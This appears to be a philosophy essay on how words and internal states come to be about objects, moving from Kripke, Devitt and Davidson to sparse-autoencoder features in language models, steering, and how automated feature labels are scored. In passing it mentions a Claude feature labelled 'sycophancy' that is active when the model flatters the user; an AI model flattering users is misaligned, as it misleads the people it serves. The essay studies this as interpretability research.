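Michaelson's account gives the most natural description of Dias's crew, who could surely talk about the island while standing on it. On this account, an utterance's place in the causal chain doesn't always determine, at the time, what it will turn out to have named. But his preferred version relies on Dias having seen the island, so it too assumes that perception already has an object.

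### The cat that peers round a corner

The other end of the chain raises the question of what a baptism attaches the name to. Kripke says little about how pointing works. Devitt holds that a name usually gets its reference from the causal link between a person and the object her perception is focused on. His favourite example is a cat called Nana. Suppose the person who names Nana sees only the cat's head poking round a corner. The experience has many causes, including light, the visible fur and the cat as she is at that moment, so something must make "Nana" the name of the whole cat throughout her life.

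This is the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Kim Sterelny named it in 1983, and he and Devitt made it widely known. The problem also arises for general words. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, explains that someone who introduces the word "horse" in front of a horse is also in front of a mammal and a vertebrate, so contact with the animal doesn't determine whether the word applies to all horses, all mammals or all vertebrates.

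Devitt and Sterelny tentatively suggest that the namer must think of the cause of her experience under some general category, such as "animal" or "material object". This helps rule out some of the candidates for what the name "Nana" refers to.

| Candidate | Does thinking of an animal exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Light reflected from Nana | Yes |
| Nana's head, or the fur on it | Yes, because part of an animal isn't normally an animal |
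| Nana at this moment | Only if a momentary stage of an animal doesn't count as an animal |
| Nana's mother | No |

Something else has to exclude the mother, as in Mandy's case. Devitt can say that the namer's perception is focused on Nana, but he then needs a theory of perception that explains why it is focused on Nana and not on her mother or the light.

The category also brings description back into a theory that Kripke had designed to avoid it. A category demands much less than a description that fits only one thing, because the causal link narrows the reference further. Still, namers can be mistaken about categories. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, mentions the idea that we could refer to kangaroos even if they turned out to be angels and not animals. If that is right, nobody needs to have the correct category in mind. A more basic objection, which Jutronić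 puts in terms of "unexplained intentionality", is that thinking of something as an animal already involves content, so a theory that relies on such thoughts can't explain how thoughts come to be about anything in the first place.

Some philosophers have therefore tried to do without the category. In 1992, Richard Miller argued that a thing causes the namer to acquire an ability to recognise things of its kind, and that this ability determines what the name refers to. Someone who meets George learns to think "George" when George is present, not when a momentary stage of George is. Jutronić replies that George and a stage of him are always present together. She also notes that people can name things they could not recognise again.

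Max Deutsch (2023) compares a naming to a glass beaker that breaks when someone pours in hot acid. The liquid breaks the glass because it is hot, not because it is acidic. In the same way, Deutsch argues, an animal in the forest causes Adam to say "I dub this an 'elephant'" because it is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic spells out the test that this comparison seems to rely on:

- if the liquid had been cold, the glass wouldn't have broken;
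- if the liquid had not been acidic, the glass would still have broken.

The test shows that heat matters to whether the glass breaks, but the thickness of the glass and the pressure in the room matter too. That isn't a puzzle, since breaking can depend on many properties, but "elephant" must pick out just one. Papic adds that every link between the elephant and Adam's words is causally relevant to his saying them. If the light hadn't reached his eyes, for example, he would have said nothing. A purely causal account of baptism therefore faces the stopping problem.

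Jutronić thinks the most promising approach builds on Neander's theory, in which perceptual states have content before the perceiver has any concepts. If natural selection can make a toad's visual state about the worm, it could also make a person's visual state about the cat, and a name could inherit its object from that state. It seems right to explain what a name refers to by what the perceptual state is about. This approach would rule out the light as the name's object if Neander's theory rules it out as the object of the visual state. But it leaves open whether "Nana" names a cat or a momentary stage of one, because both reflect the same light.

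### Two cats and one name

McKinsey argues that there is another reason speakers need descriptions. In his version of one of Devitt's examples, a man has raised his cat Nana from a kitten. He comes home with a friend, sees Nana's offspring Jemima on the kitchen floor, and says "This is Nana". Nana is responsible for his ability to use the name, while Jemima is responsible for his using it now. He has both cats in mind, but his statement is false because the name refers only to Nana.

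McKinsey explains this by ranking the man's intentions. He intends "Nana" to refer to the cat in front of him only because he intends it to refer to the cat he raised and believes they are the same cat. The intention about the cat he raised is therefore primary and determines the reference. But it picks out Nana by a description, "the cat I raised from a kitten", and a causal theorist would want to avoid relying on a description.

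A causal theorist might reply that the man simply intends to refer to Nana, and that a causal chain makes this intention about her. McKinsey answers that people can know what they have decided to do without investigating the past. If intending to refer to Cicero required a certain causal history, nobody could know that they intended to do so without historical research. McKinsey concludes that causal theorists must either accept descriptions or find some other kind of intention, and he doubts that there is one.

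The argument about self-knowledge is the weaker part of his case, because a speaker, like the person at the gate, can know whom she has in mind without knowing what makes this true.

McKinsey also has to explain how people can refer to someone they know little about or are wrong about. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had really proved the theorem for which the logician Kurt Gödel is famous. He argued that people who know Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem would still be talking about him, not Schmidt, when they used his name. McKinsey agrees, and says that their primary intention is to refer to the logician they have heard others call "Gödel". To find out who that is, we have to trace the name back through other speakers until we reach someone whose intention doesn't depend on anyone else's reference.

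McKinsey's theory keeps Kripke's chain and adds a description at each link. It requires no description when the speaker is perceiving the thing, so at a typical baptism it too relies on perception to determine which object is named. The description of Nana as the cat he raised excludes the light and Nana's mother, but only because "cat" and "raised" already have meanings.

### Intention and taking

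Kripke's intentions and Strawson's "taking" are both states of mind that select one object from the candidates supplied by causal history. Kripke's account of names is clearer about how the selection works because, unlike a taking, the intention of someone who borrows a name includes a rule, which is to refer to whatever the other speaker referred to.

But the rule works only when there is an earlier reference to copy, so intention explains how reference spreads between people but not how it begins. At a baptism the namer has no earlier reference and has to think of something as "that animal". This is much like Lucy taking the shape in the mist to be a physical object over there, and seems to presuppose aboutness in the same way.

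Names help with a gap in Strawson's theory, which doesn't say what makes a causal connection "suitable". If Lucy has only read about Mandy, Kripke's chain is a good answer, provided that learning a name is enough for someone to think about its bearer. Evans agreed that names are easy to acquire, but he required a thinker to know which object they are thinking about. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these two views are in tension and that Evans would have to change them substantially. Devitt rejects that requirement because people often think about Cicero without being able to say which Roman he was.

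Segal suggests a link between names and their bearers that relies less on intention. Someone's concept of Paris refers to Paris if her readiness to change her beliefs about it is suitably sensitive to what Paris is like. Other speakers form the chain that carries this information. Segal admits it is hard to say which kind of sensitivity is suitable. A newspaper reader's beliefs about Paris are also sensitive to what the newspaper prints, and a false report would change them even if Paris had stayed the same.

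### Nerve endings or the shared cause

Quine and Donald Davidson disagreed over a similar choice about the meaning of whole sentences. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. On his proximal view, the linguist should match sentences by the sensory stimulation that prompts speakers to accept them, so meaning depends on what happens at the speaker's nerve endings. On Davidson's distal view, meaning depends on the objects and events that cause speakers to accept a sentence. Davidson also found a distal strand in Quine's own work, and Vilardo's *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (2025) looks for it in *Word and Object*.

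Greimann (2005) describes Davidson's main argument, from a 1990 paper, that a linguist who followed the proximal view could translate a speaker correctly and still find him massively mistaken. Suppose horses stimulate a man's nerves exactly as cows stimulate ours. Whenever a horse walks past, he says "vark". A linguist who goes by nerve stimulation will translate this as "there's a cow" and conclude that the man is wrong every time. On the distal view, he is correctly saying that there's a horse.

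Quine could reply that real people's senses are similar enough for the two methods to give much the same translations. That would show that the methods rarely disagree, but it wouldn't show which is correct when they do, and the distal translation of "vark" is plainly better. Davidson still needs to explain why the horse is the relevant cause, since the man's nerve endings also cause him to speak.

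Davidson's answer is triangulation. In *Triangulating Triangulation*, James quotes his definition, which requires two or more creatures to respond at the same time to "common distal stimuli" and to each other's responses. Davidson's example is a child learning the word "table".

1. Tables cause the child to make a sound like "table".
2. The teacher sees the tables too, and notices that the child makes similar sounds when they are there.
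3. The teacher rewards or corrects the child, who adjusts what she says.
4. One causal line runs from the table to the child and another from the table to the teacher. The word is about the thing where these lines meet.

The causal chains from the table to the child and to the teacher pass through different retinas, so triangulation excludes both retinas and the nerve signals that follow. It even excludes the last group of neurons before the child's response, since two people don't share any neurons. Those last neurons were a problem in Dretske's kangaroo rat example.

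Yet the child and the teacher share many causes besides the table, including the lamp that lights the room, the carpenter who made the table and the tree the wood came from. Choosing the most recent shared cause would exclude the carpenter and the tree, but it would favour the table's visible surface over the table. As with Nana, someone has to be thinking of the thing as a table.

The teacher can do that because she already has the concept. She classes the child's responses together because she sees that they all occur near tables. That may explain how a child joins a community of speakers, but it doesn't explain how the teacher's own thoughts came to be about tables. Davidson insisted that triangulation gives words their content and isn't just a way of grasping meanings that already exist. If so, it must also work for two creatures who don't yet have any thoughts about tables, and neither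 of them can supply the missing category. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, notes that many philosophers see triangulation as a source of externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker. That dependence could be real even if triangulation doesn't select a single outside thing.

Davidson also held that only creatures with language can think, so his account leaves out toads, kangaroo rats and babies. He could accept that a toad has no thoughts, but its visual state still seems to be about a worm rather than a retinal image, and this doesn't depend on a second toad observing the same worm. The toad's need to eat plays the role the teacher was supposed to play for the child, because it makes success depend on something outside the toad's sensory system.

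## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from an enormous amount of human writing. It has nothing like the toad's need to eat, and no teacher has ever pointed out a table to it. In May 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that something inside one of their models, Claude 3 Sonnet, became strongly active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. They called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and it is natural to say it represents the bridge. But the bridge affected the model only through a long series of other causes, including what people had written about it. Something has to explain why the feature is about the bridge and not about one of those other causes.

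### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then changes these numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activity there. Single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers suspect that a model represents a concept by a direction, which is a particular pattern across many of the numbers. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other, so a model could represent far more concepts than it has units.

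Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features out of a very large set. Let x be the activity for one token, halfway through the model. The autoencoder first works out how active each feature is:

f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i).

Here e_i is the pattern that activates feature i, and b_i is a constant that makes the feature easier or harder to activate. The product e_i · x is large when x resembles the pattern, and a negative total counts as zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features:

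x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where d_i is the direction of feature i and c is another constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the average value of

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x)|d₁| + f₂(x)|d₂| + …).

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight.

An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activity is two numbers, x = (3, 4), and three features have the unit directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x from the first two features as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or from the third alone as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower.

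The largest of Templeton and colleagues' three autoencoders had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active for any one token. The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original. About 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

The procedure does not specify bridges or any other subject, so researchers find out what a feature responds to afterwards, by looking at what activates it. The strongest activations of the bridge feature were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while similar bridges and other tourist attractions activated it weakly. Templeton and colleagues also tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. In every example they showed, the bridge feature had the highest average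 activity of all the features. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activity produced by text.

To test the feature's effects, the researchers used steering, which means setting a feature's activity artificially. If k is the chosen level, the new activity is in effect

x + (k − f_i(x))d_i.

With the bridge feature held at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives an example from a version that Anthropic briefly let the public try. Asked about its physical form, Claude would normally say that it was an AI and had none, but the steered version said that its physical form was the bridge itself and praised its orange colour.

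Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old, and sparse autoencoders, the method used to find the bridge feature, have had a mixed record since. In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that a simpler classifier trained on labelled examples was better at detecting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. On AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, simpler methods were also better at steering models. Anthropic went on to use related networks to trace how features affect one another. The features that researchers find also depend on the autoencoder. One with about a million features had a feature for popular tourist attractions, which responded to the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel as well as the bridge. The later results make it less safe to assume that such features are the model's own basic units, though they don't undermine the observations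 about the bridge feature.

### The label and the feature

The words "Golden Gate Bridge" in the researchers' list refer to the bridge because English speakers use them that way. They would still refer to it if someone had attached them to the wrong feature. The label's reference is therefore no evidence that the feature represents the bridge, or anything at all.

Templeton and colleagues describe the feature in two ways without remarking on the difference. They label it with the name of the bridge, but they explain that it responds to "descriptions of or references to" the bridge. The label refers to the distal object, whereas the explanation refers to the model's input text, which is closer to the feature in the causal chain.

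A label can also accurately describe when a feature is active without giving the feature's content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses another of Claude's features, labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters the user. He points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The feature might mark a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than represent that tendency.

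It is also unclear what would count as an error by the bridge feature. The thought "there's a cow" is false if there is no cow, but the bridge feature is rightly active when someone writes that they have never been near the bridge. Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, which can be true or false. The concepts *kill* and *humans* might both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". If the bridge feature is like a concept, it isn't true or false by itself, but the model can still apply it to the wrong thing. For example, strong activation by a photograph of the red suspension bridge in Lisbon would be a mistake if the feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it stands for red suspension bridges.

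### From the bridge to the model's words

The causal chain from the bridge to the feature is longer than the one from the cow to the thought at the gate, and it has different kinds of links.

| Link | Is it about the bridge? |
|---|---|
| The engineers who designed the bridge | No |
| The bridge | It is the distal object |
| Light from the bridge | No |
| The perceptions and thoughts of people who saw it | Yes |
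| Their texts and photographs | Yes |
| The tokens and image data that encode these | Yes, if a copy of a text is about whatever the text is about |
| Activity in Claude's earlier layers | Disputed |
| The bridge feature | Disputed |
| Claude's words about the bridge | Disputed |

The causal chain has two parts. Training on texts about the bridge gives the model the feature, and a user's prompt later activates it. As with Lucy's thought of Mandy, the trigger needn't involve the object itself, since a user could type the bridge's name at random. Any connection to the actual bridge must therefore come mainly from training.

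Unlike the light and the retinal image in the perception of a cow, some of the links between the bridge and the feature are already about the object, because the people who wrote the texts were thinking about the bridge. This might make the problem easier, since the feature could take its object from theirs. But the feature could also be about *mentions* of the bridge, in the way that a librarian's index card might record which books discuss it. A third possibility is that the feature is about its effects rather than its causes. The model's task is to predict text, so the feature might be about the words that are likely to come next, such as "San Francisco" or "fog".

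### Many channels, and a cell that responds to one actress

Dretske argued that the kangaroo rat's internal state was about snakes because the rat could detect them by sight or sound. The bridge feature seems an even better case, since it responds to different languages and to pictures. It can't be about the English phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", because the Greek sentence activates it without containing that phrase. It also can't be about a certain arrangement of orange pixels, because text activates it too.

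But the rat's cues had nothing obvious in common except that they came from snakes, whereas the texts and photographs share more than a source, since they are all about the bridge. "A mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge" describes a single property rather than an open-ended list, so an objection to "or" contents doesn't exclude it. The argument from many channels does show that any accurate description of what activates the feature has to refer to the bridge, but it doesn't settle whether the feature is about the bridge or about material that is about the bridge. The argument also has the same problem with junctions as before, because the different languages and the pictures may all affect the feature through one earlier stage of activity.

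Some cells in the human brain behave similarly. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in the temporal lobe to find the source of their seizures. Of 993 units, each a single cell or a small group, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, place or thing. One cell in the hippocampus fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. As with the bridge feature, a few of the cells also responded to closely associated things. One that fired for Jennifer Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

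The patient had presumably never met Halle Berry and had learned about her from films, magazines and other people, so the causal chain from Berry to the cell also ran through things that were about her. If the cell nevertheless helps the patient to think about Berry, then depending on human texts doesn't by itself prevent the bridge feature from being about the bridge.

The recordings would look the same if the cell were about pictures and mentions of Berry, though, so they don't explain why it is about Berry herself. That alternative seems silly only because we already know that people can think about actresses, and we interpret the cell accordingly. We can't assume that Claude can think about bridges.

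Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement between different models can't determine what the models represent. They are replying to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, which holds that as models of different types get larger, they increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, because they are all approximating a single reality. One of Landau and Keren's reasons is, in effect, the stopping problem. Two models could agree perfectly that one passage about the bridge resembles another, whether their internal states were about bridges or about passages. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that much of the reported agreement disappeared after correcting for this.

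### What did training reward?

Neander's answer depends on what a system was selected for responding to. A language model such as Claude learns by a kind of selection, in which changes to the network survive if they make the right next token more probable. The answer therefore depends on whether these changes survived because the model responded to the bridge or because it responded to texts.

An invented example suggests that it was texts. Suppose that 90% of the texts that mention the bridge's colour wrongly say it is blue, and the rest say it is orange. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and "orange" 0.1 has an average penalty of

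−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A model that instead gives "orange" 0.9 and "blue" 0.1 has an average penalty of

−0.9 log₂ 0.1 − 0.1 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 3.0 bits.

Training strongly favours the first model, although the bridge is orange, because success in training depends on predicting the texts, even where they are wrong about the bridge. The Pure Observer had the same problem, since it could check its forecasts of rain only against its own later inputs.

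For one feature to help predict many texts, the texts must share a topic, but the topic need not be real. Someone who thinks the feature is about the bridge could reply that texts about its colour, length and fog fit together because they describe a single real bridge, and that this is why one feature is so useful for predicting them all. This is true of most texts about the bridge. But texts about Sherlock Holmes also fit together, and a feature that responded to every mention of Holmes would help prediction in the same way, although he never existed.

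In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that predicting tokens, which they call the model's proximate function, isn't enough. They argue that further training can give a model an ultimate function that involves the world. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The model produces several answers to the same question.
2. People rank the answers by standards that include truthfulness.
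3. A second model learns to predict these rankings.
4. The language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

If the standard is truth, the answer that the bridge is blue fails, no matter how often people have written that it is. The model's function is then to produce true statements, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one.

This is a good reason to think that the model's *answers* can be about the bridge. But the score depends directly on what the second model predicts people will approve of. If all the rankers believed the bridge was blue, "blue" would score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that a child also learns from a teacher who may be mistaken, and that the teacher's corrections still concern tables, not the teacher's opinions. That argument seems fair where rankers check the facts, since their rankings then depend on the facts,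 but it is weaker where they just pick the answer that sounds right.

Even if the answers are about the bridge, it takes a further step to show that the feature is too. Templeton and colleagues studied Claude after this sort of fine-tuning, but they say that their method also works on the earlier version. Suppose that the earlier version already had a feature that responded to all the same inputs. On this theory, the feature might have been about texts at first and become about the bridge only after people had ranked enough answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that examples in a prompt might give a model temporary functions involving the world, so some content could come earlier. There would still be no obvious moment when the feature's object changed, just as there was none for the robot that moved from a simulation to a real room.

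Photographs of the bridge don't solve the problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière show with a thought experiment. Millions of people wear an implant that records everything they see, hear and do, and a model learns to predict what comes next in the recordings. The model's word for a dog would have rich connections with how dogs look and sound, but the model would still be predicting recordings of other people's contact with the world. Connections between a word and a picture link one representation to another, and don't explain how either comes to be about a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that a direct connection with things in the world is what matters here, but argues that how a language model could have one is still an unsolved problem.

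### What the later layers need

Millikan and Papineau explain a representation's content by what happens after it. The bridge feature clearly has something like a consumer, because later layers use the activity in the middle of the model to produce its output, and steering changes that output predictably. Beckmann and Queloz regard this as evidence that the feature is more than a by-product correlated with mentions of the bridge. They cite Yetman and Williams's condition that a feature represents a thing only if it helps cause the model's reliable behaviour concerning that thing and the model's use of the feature explains the model's success.

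Steering gives good evidence for the first part of this condition, although holding a feature at ten times its maximum shows what it can do, not what it usually does. The other part again depends on what counts as success. If the later layers succeed by predicting the next token, they need the text to be about the bridge. Given that it is, the state of the bridge itself makes no further difference:

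P(correct token | feature, text about the bridge, bridge) = P(correct token | feature, text about the bridge).

The feature would be just as useful for predicting the text of a 1995 travel book if the bridge had fallen down last night. The text, a proximal cause, therefore screens off the bridge, the distal object, whereas in the toad's case the worm screened off the retinal image. If success means predicting text, a theory based on use implies that the feature is about the text.

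The result changes if success means helping someone. A user who asks Claude how to walk across the bridge succeeds only if the answer is correct about the bridge. If feedback from such users, or from tasks that a model carries out for itself, helps explain why the model keeps using the feature, the bridge becomes a good candidate for the feature's content on Shea's account as well as Papineau's. A theory based on use can therefore give different results for different language models, depending on how people trained them and what they use them for.

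Some other features avoid the difficulty because their object is in the prompt. Templeton and colleagues found one that responded to mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelt variable name, in several programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When they raised its activity, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the mistake. The mistake is in the text the model is processing, and the correct prediction depends on whether the mistake is really there. One can still ask why the feature isn't about activity in an earlier layer, but its object isn't outside the text, as the bridge is.

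Chalmers observes that theories of content usually rely on information, use or both, and that researchers who interpret networks do much the same. These researchers ask what activates a feature and what happens when they change it. The bridge feature is an appealing example because it does well on both tests, but a feature that represented mentions of the bridge would do equally well. It would respond to the same texts, and increasing its activation would make the model continue as if the conversation were about the bridge.

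### Borrowing from human speakers

Kripke's account of names offers another way to connect the model with the bridge. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply it to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024).

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might happen to trace it in the sand, or a logic student might send it in a message after reading one short article about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The student has still said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that the student belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

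A language model that produces the same sentence after training on the same article might be like the student. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's lack of experience with Peano can't settle the matter, because the student has none either. The texts in its training data are more than strings of symbols, since each has a history that connects its words to things. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community, which they leave open, though they point out that a chatbot looks much more like the student than like the ants. Cappelen and Dever agree that such words can refer but, according to Mandelkern and Linzen, think the standard accounts are too centred on human beings to apply to language models unchanged.

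The most serious objection concerns intention. Kripke required someone who learns a name to intend to use it as others do. If that intention requires explicit thought about reference or communities, small children don't have it, although they use names successfully. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore consider an implicit intention to go along with other speakers, and don't claim to know whether a model can have one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which argues for the opposite view, replies that someone can intend to refer to a thing without knowing anything about its nature. The student's ignorance therefore shows that reference is possible without knowledge, but not that it is possible without intention. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether intention is necessary.

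The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has argued that we should apply theories of linguistic rather than mental content to a model's words. Words get their meaning from a language that already exists, so Claude's words could be meaningful even if none of its internal states met the conditions for a thought. This seems the most promising defence of the claim that "Golden Gate Bridge" in Claude's output refers to the bridge, but it doesn't support the claim that the feature refers to the bridge.

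Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the idea of borrowing to internal states. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have told them. The same might be true of a language model, as one more link in the chain of testimony. Chalmers also finds it plausible that language models inherit meanings from the language they use, though he calls it "tricky" whether their attitudes are mainly about words or about the world.

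However, the right history isn't enough for a state to inherit a word's object. A spelling checker may contain an entry for "Golden Gate" because people named a strait in California and wrote about it, but the entry is for a spelling and doesn't represent the strait. The bridge feature responds to different names and descriptions of one thing, but a more sophisticated index could do that too. In Kripke's account, a person who borrows a name takes over its referent because she intends to, and something in the model would have to play the role of that intention.

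### No experience, or no need for a fact

On Strawson's view, the feature has no object unless Claude has conscious experience. Without it, Claude's words would get their aboutness from people, as road signs do. The activation tests and the steering couldn't change this conclusion, since neither measures experience. Even if Claude were conscious, Strawson would need to show that Claude took some experience to be of the bridge, and that the feature helped it do so. His view depends on the claim that nothing without experience can have a definite object, and the bacterium is a reason to doubt that claim.

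Chalmers tries to keep consciousness out of interpreting AI systems. He suggests a broad notion of representation that applies even to a thermostat, which can represent the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming for 70. This may be sensible for researchers who don't want to settle whether a model has a mind. It doesn't avoid the stopping problem, because one can still ask whether the thermostat represents the temperature of the room or of its own sensor.

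Chalmers also considers what to do if content depends on a system's surroundings. Suppose a distant planet had a different bridge with the same history and appearance, and its inhabitants had written exactly the same texts about it. A model trained there could be identical to Claude on the inside, but by Kripke's and Putnam's reasoning its words would refer to the other bridge. An interpreter who could see only the inside of the two models couldn't tell which bridge either was talking about. One of Chalmers's suggestions is to supply facts about the environment as well. Another is to settle for narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. The feature's label might then be a description, such as "the orange bridge in the city called San Francisco". That would be enough for many purposes, but it would leave open what makes the feature correspond to the description and not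 to texts that fit it.

Egan's view of neuroscience suggests that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is a gloss that helps people understand what the model is doing. Someone who wants to know why Claude keeps bringing up San Francisco can use the name of the bridge, and someone studying how it predicts text may prefer "mentions of the bridge", without either being wrong.

This is probably correct as an account of how researchers use the label. Their tests don't distinguish the bridge from mentions of it, and they can predict the effects of steering without deciding which of the two the feature represents. But the choice sometimes matters. If most of the training texts said that the bridge was blue, and the model gave that answer, its internal states might misrepresent the bridge or correctly represent what people write about it. No one could tell from a convenient label alone whether the model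 was mistaken or was only reporting a common mistake.

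## Features labelled as reasoning, and how labels are tested

An autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another check them. The check measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, but a label can predict this well and still name the wrong cause in the chain. In 2026, researchers tested a group of supposed reasoning features and found that most seemed to respond to words that often accompany reasoning.

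### How a feature gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure with five steps.

1. They run the model on ten million tokens of text and record when each feature is active.
2. For each feature, they choose 40 short passages that activate it, and mark the words where it is active.
3. They show these passages to a language model, which writes a label. If the marked words include "return", "retreat" and "regression", the label might be "words for going back".
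4. They give the label and some new passages to a language model, which predicts which of the passages activate the feature.
5. They score the label by comparing the predictions with the feature's real activity.

Writing labels this way costs about $200 for a million features. Labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be precise but miss weaker cases, while labels based on passages from the whole range of activations can be too vague.

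*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the score as simple accuracy:

score = passages predicted correctly / passages tested.

Paulo and colleagues say that each feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Predicting "inactive" every time would therefore almost always be right on ordinary text, so test sets need a much larger share of activating passages. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the test for each feature has up to 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones. It also has up to 50 passages that activate a similar feature but not this one, which helps to show whether the label is specific enough.

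A label can score highly without distinguishing its feature from others. According to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), the ten most common labels in one collection cover 38.9% of the labelled features, and about a hundred features have the label "plural nouns". If that label scores 0.95 for one of them, plural nouns are a good guide to when the feature is active, but the score doesn't show how that feature differs from the others with the same label.

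Scorers can also do well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) looks at tests that mark certain words in each passage. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, a rule that used only the marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had the labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive and negative examples. In a separate test with more natural passages, predictions correlated with the features' real activity at 0.331 when based on the right labels and 0.013 when based on shuffled ones. The labels do contain some information, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a scorer could do without them.

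### Two labels that nearly always agree

Suppose a feature responds only to certain words, such as "wait", "therefore" and "let's", and a language model labels it "reasoning". An invented test set of 1,000 texts might look like this.

| | Texts with the words | Texts without the words |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with reasoning | 475 | 25 |
| Texts without reasoning | 25 | 475 |

The feature is active in the 500 texts with the words. The label "reasoning" correctly predicts the 475 active texts with reasoning and the 475 inactive texts without it, so its accuracy is

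(475 + 475) / 1,000 = 95%.

The label "these words" would be 100% accurate, but the procedure scores only the label the language model proposed. Even if someone tested both, "these words" might score lower, because reasoning may be easier to recognise than a particular set of words. If the scorer recognised reasoning perfectly but misjudged the words in 60 of the texts, "these words" would score 94%, which is lower than the score for "reasoning".

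The score also depends on the mix of texts. Only 50 of the 1,000 texts separate the two labels, so a random sample of 100 would contain about five of them. In a test of 100 texts where 50 had the words or the reasoning but not both, the accuracy of "reasoning" would fall to 50%, although neither the feature nor the label had changed. The mistake is clear only if someone thinks of the rival label and looks for texts that separate the two.

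### The search for reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for such texts. Earlier studies had compared a model's activity on texts that work through a problem step by step with its activity on other texts, and treated the features that differed most as reasoning features. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary.

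"Reasoning" could mean several things. If it means the thinking that led someone to write the text, it comes before the words in the causal chain, and deciding which of the two a feature represents is a case of the stopping problem. If it means the logical structure of the text, then reasoning and vocabulary are two properties of the same text, as in the vertical problem. Some researchers hope that these features reflect the model's own reasoning, which would be a third meaning. Ma and colleagues mostly test the features on existing texts, so their results bear more directly on the first two.

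They used six models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma and Llama families. One was a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. The reasoning texts came from worked mathematics problems and from answers to general questions, and the other texts came from a large general collection. For each feature, Ma and colleagues took its highest activity in each passage and calculated

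d = (average for reasoning texts − average for other texts) / standard deviation.

This measure, Cohen's d, expresses the difference between two means in units of standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the highest d in each setting (a combination of model, layer and set of reasoning texts). In the main settings, the average d of these features was between 0.675 and 1.043, so the features separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

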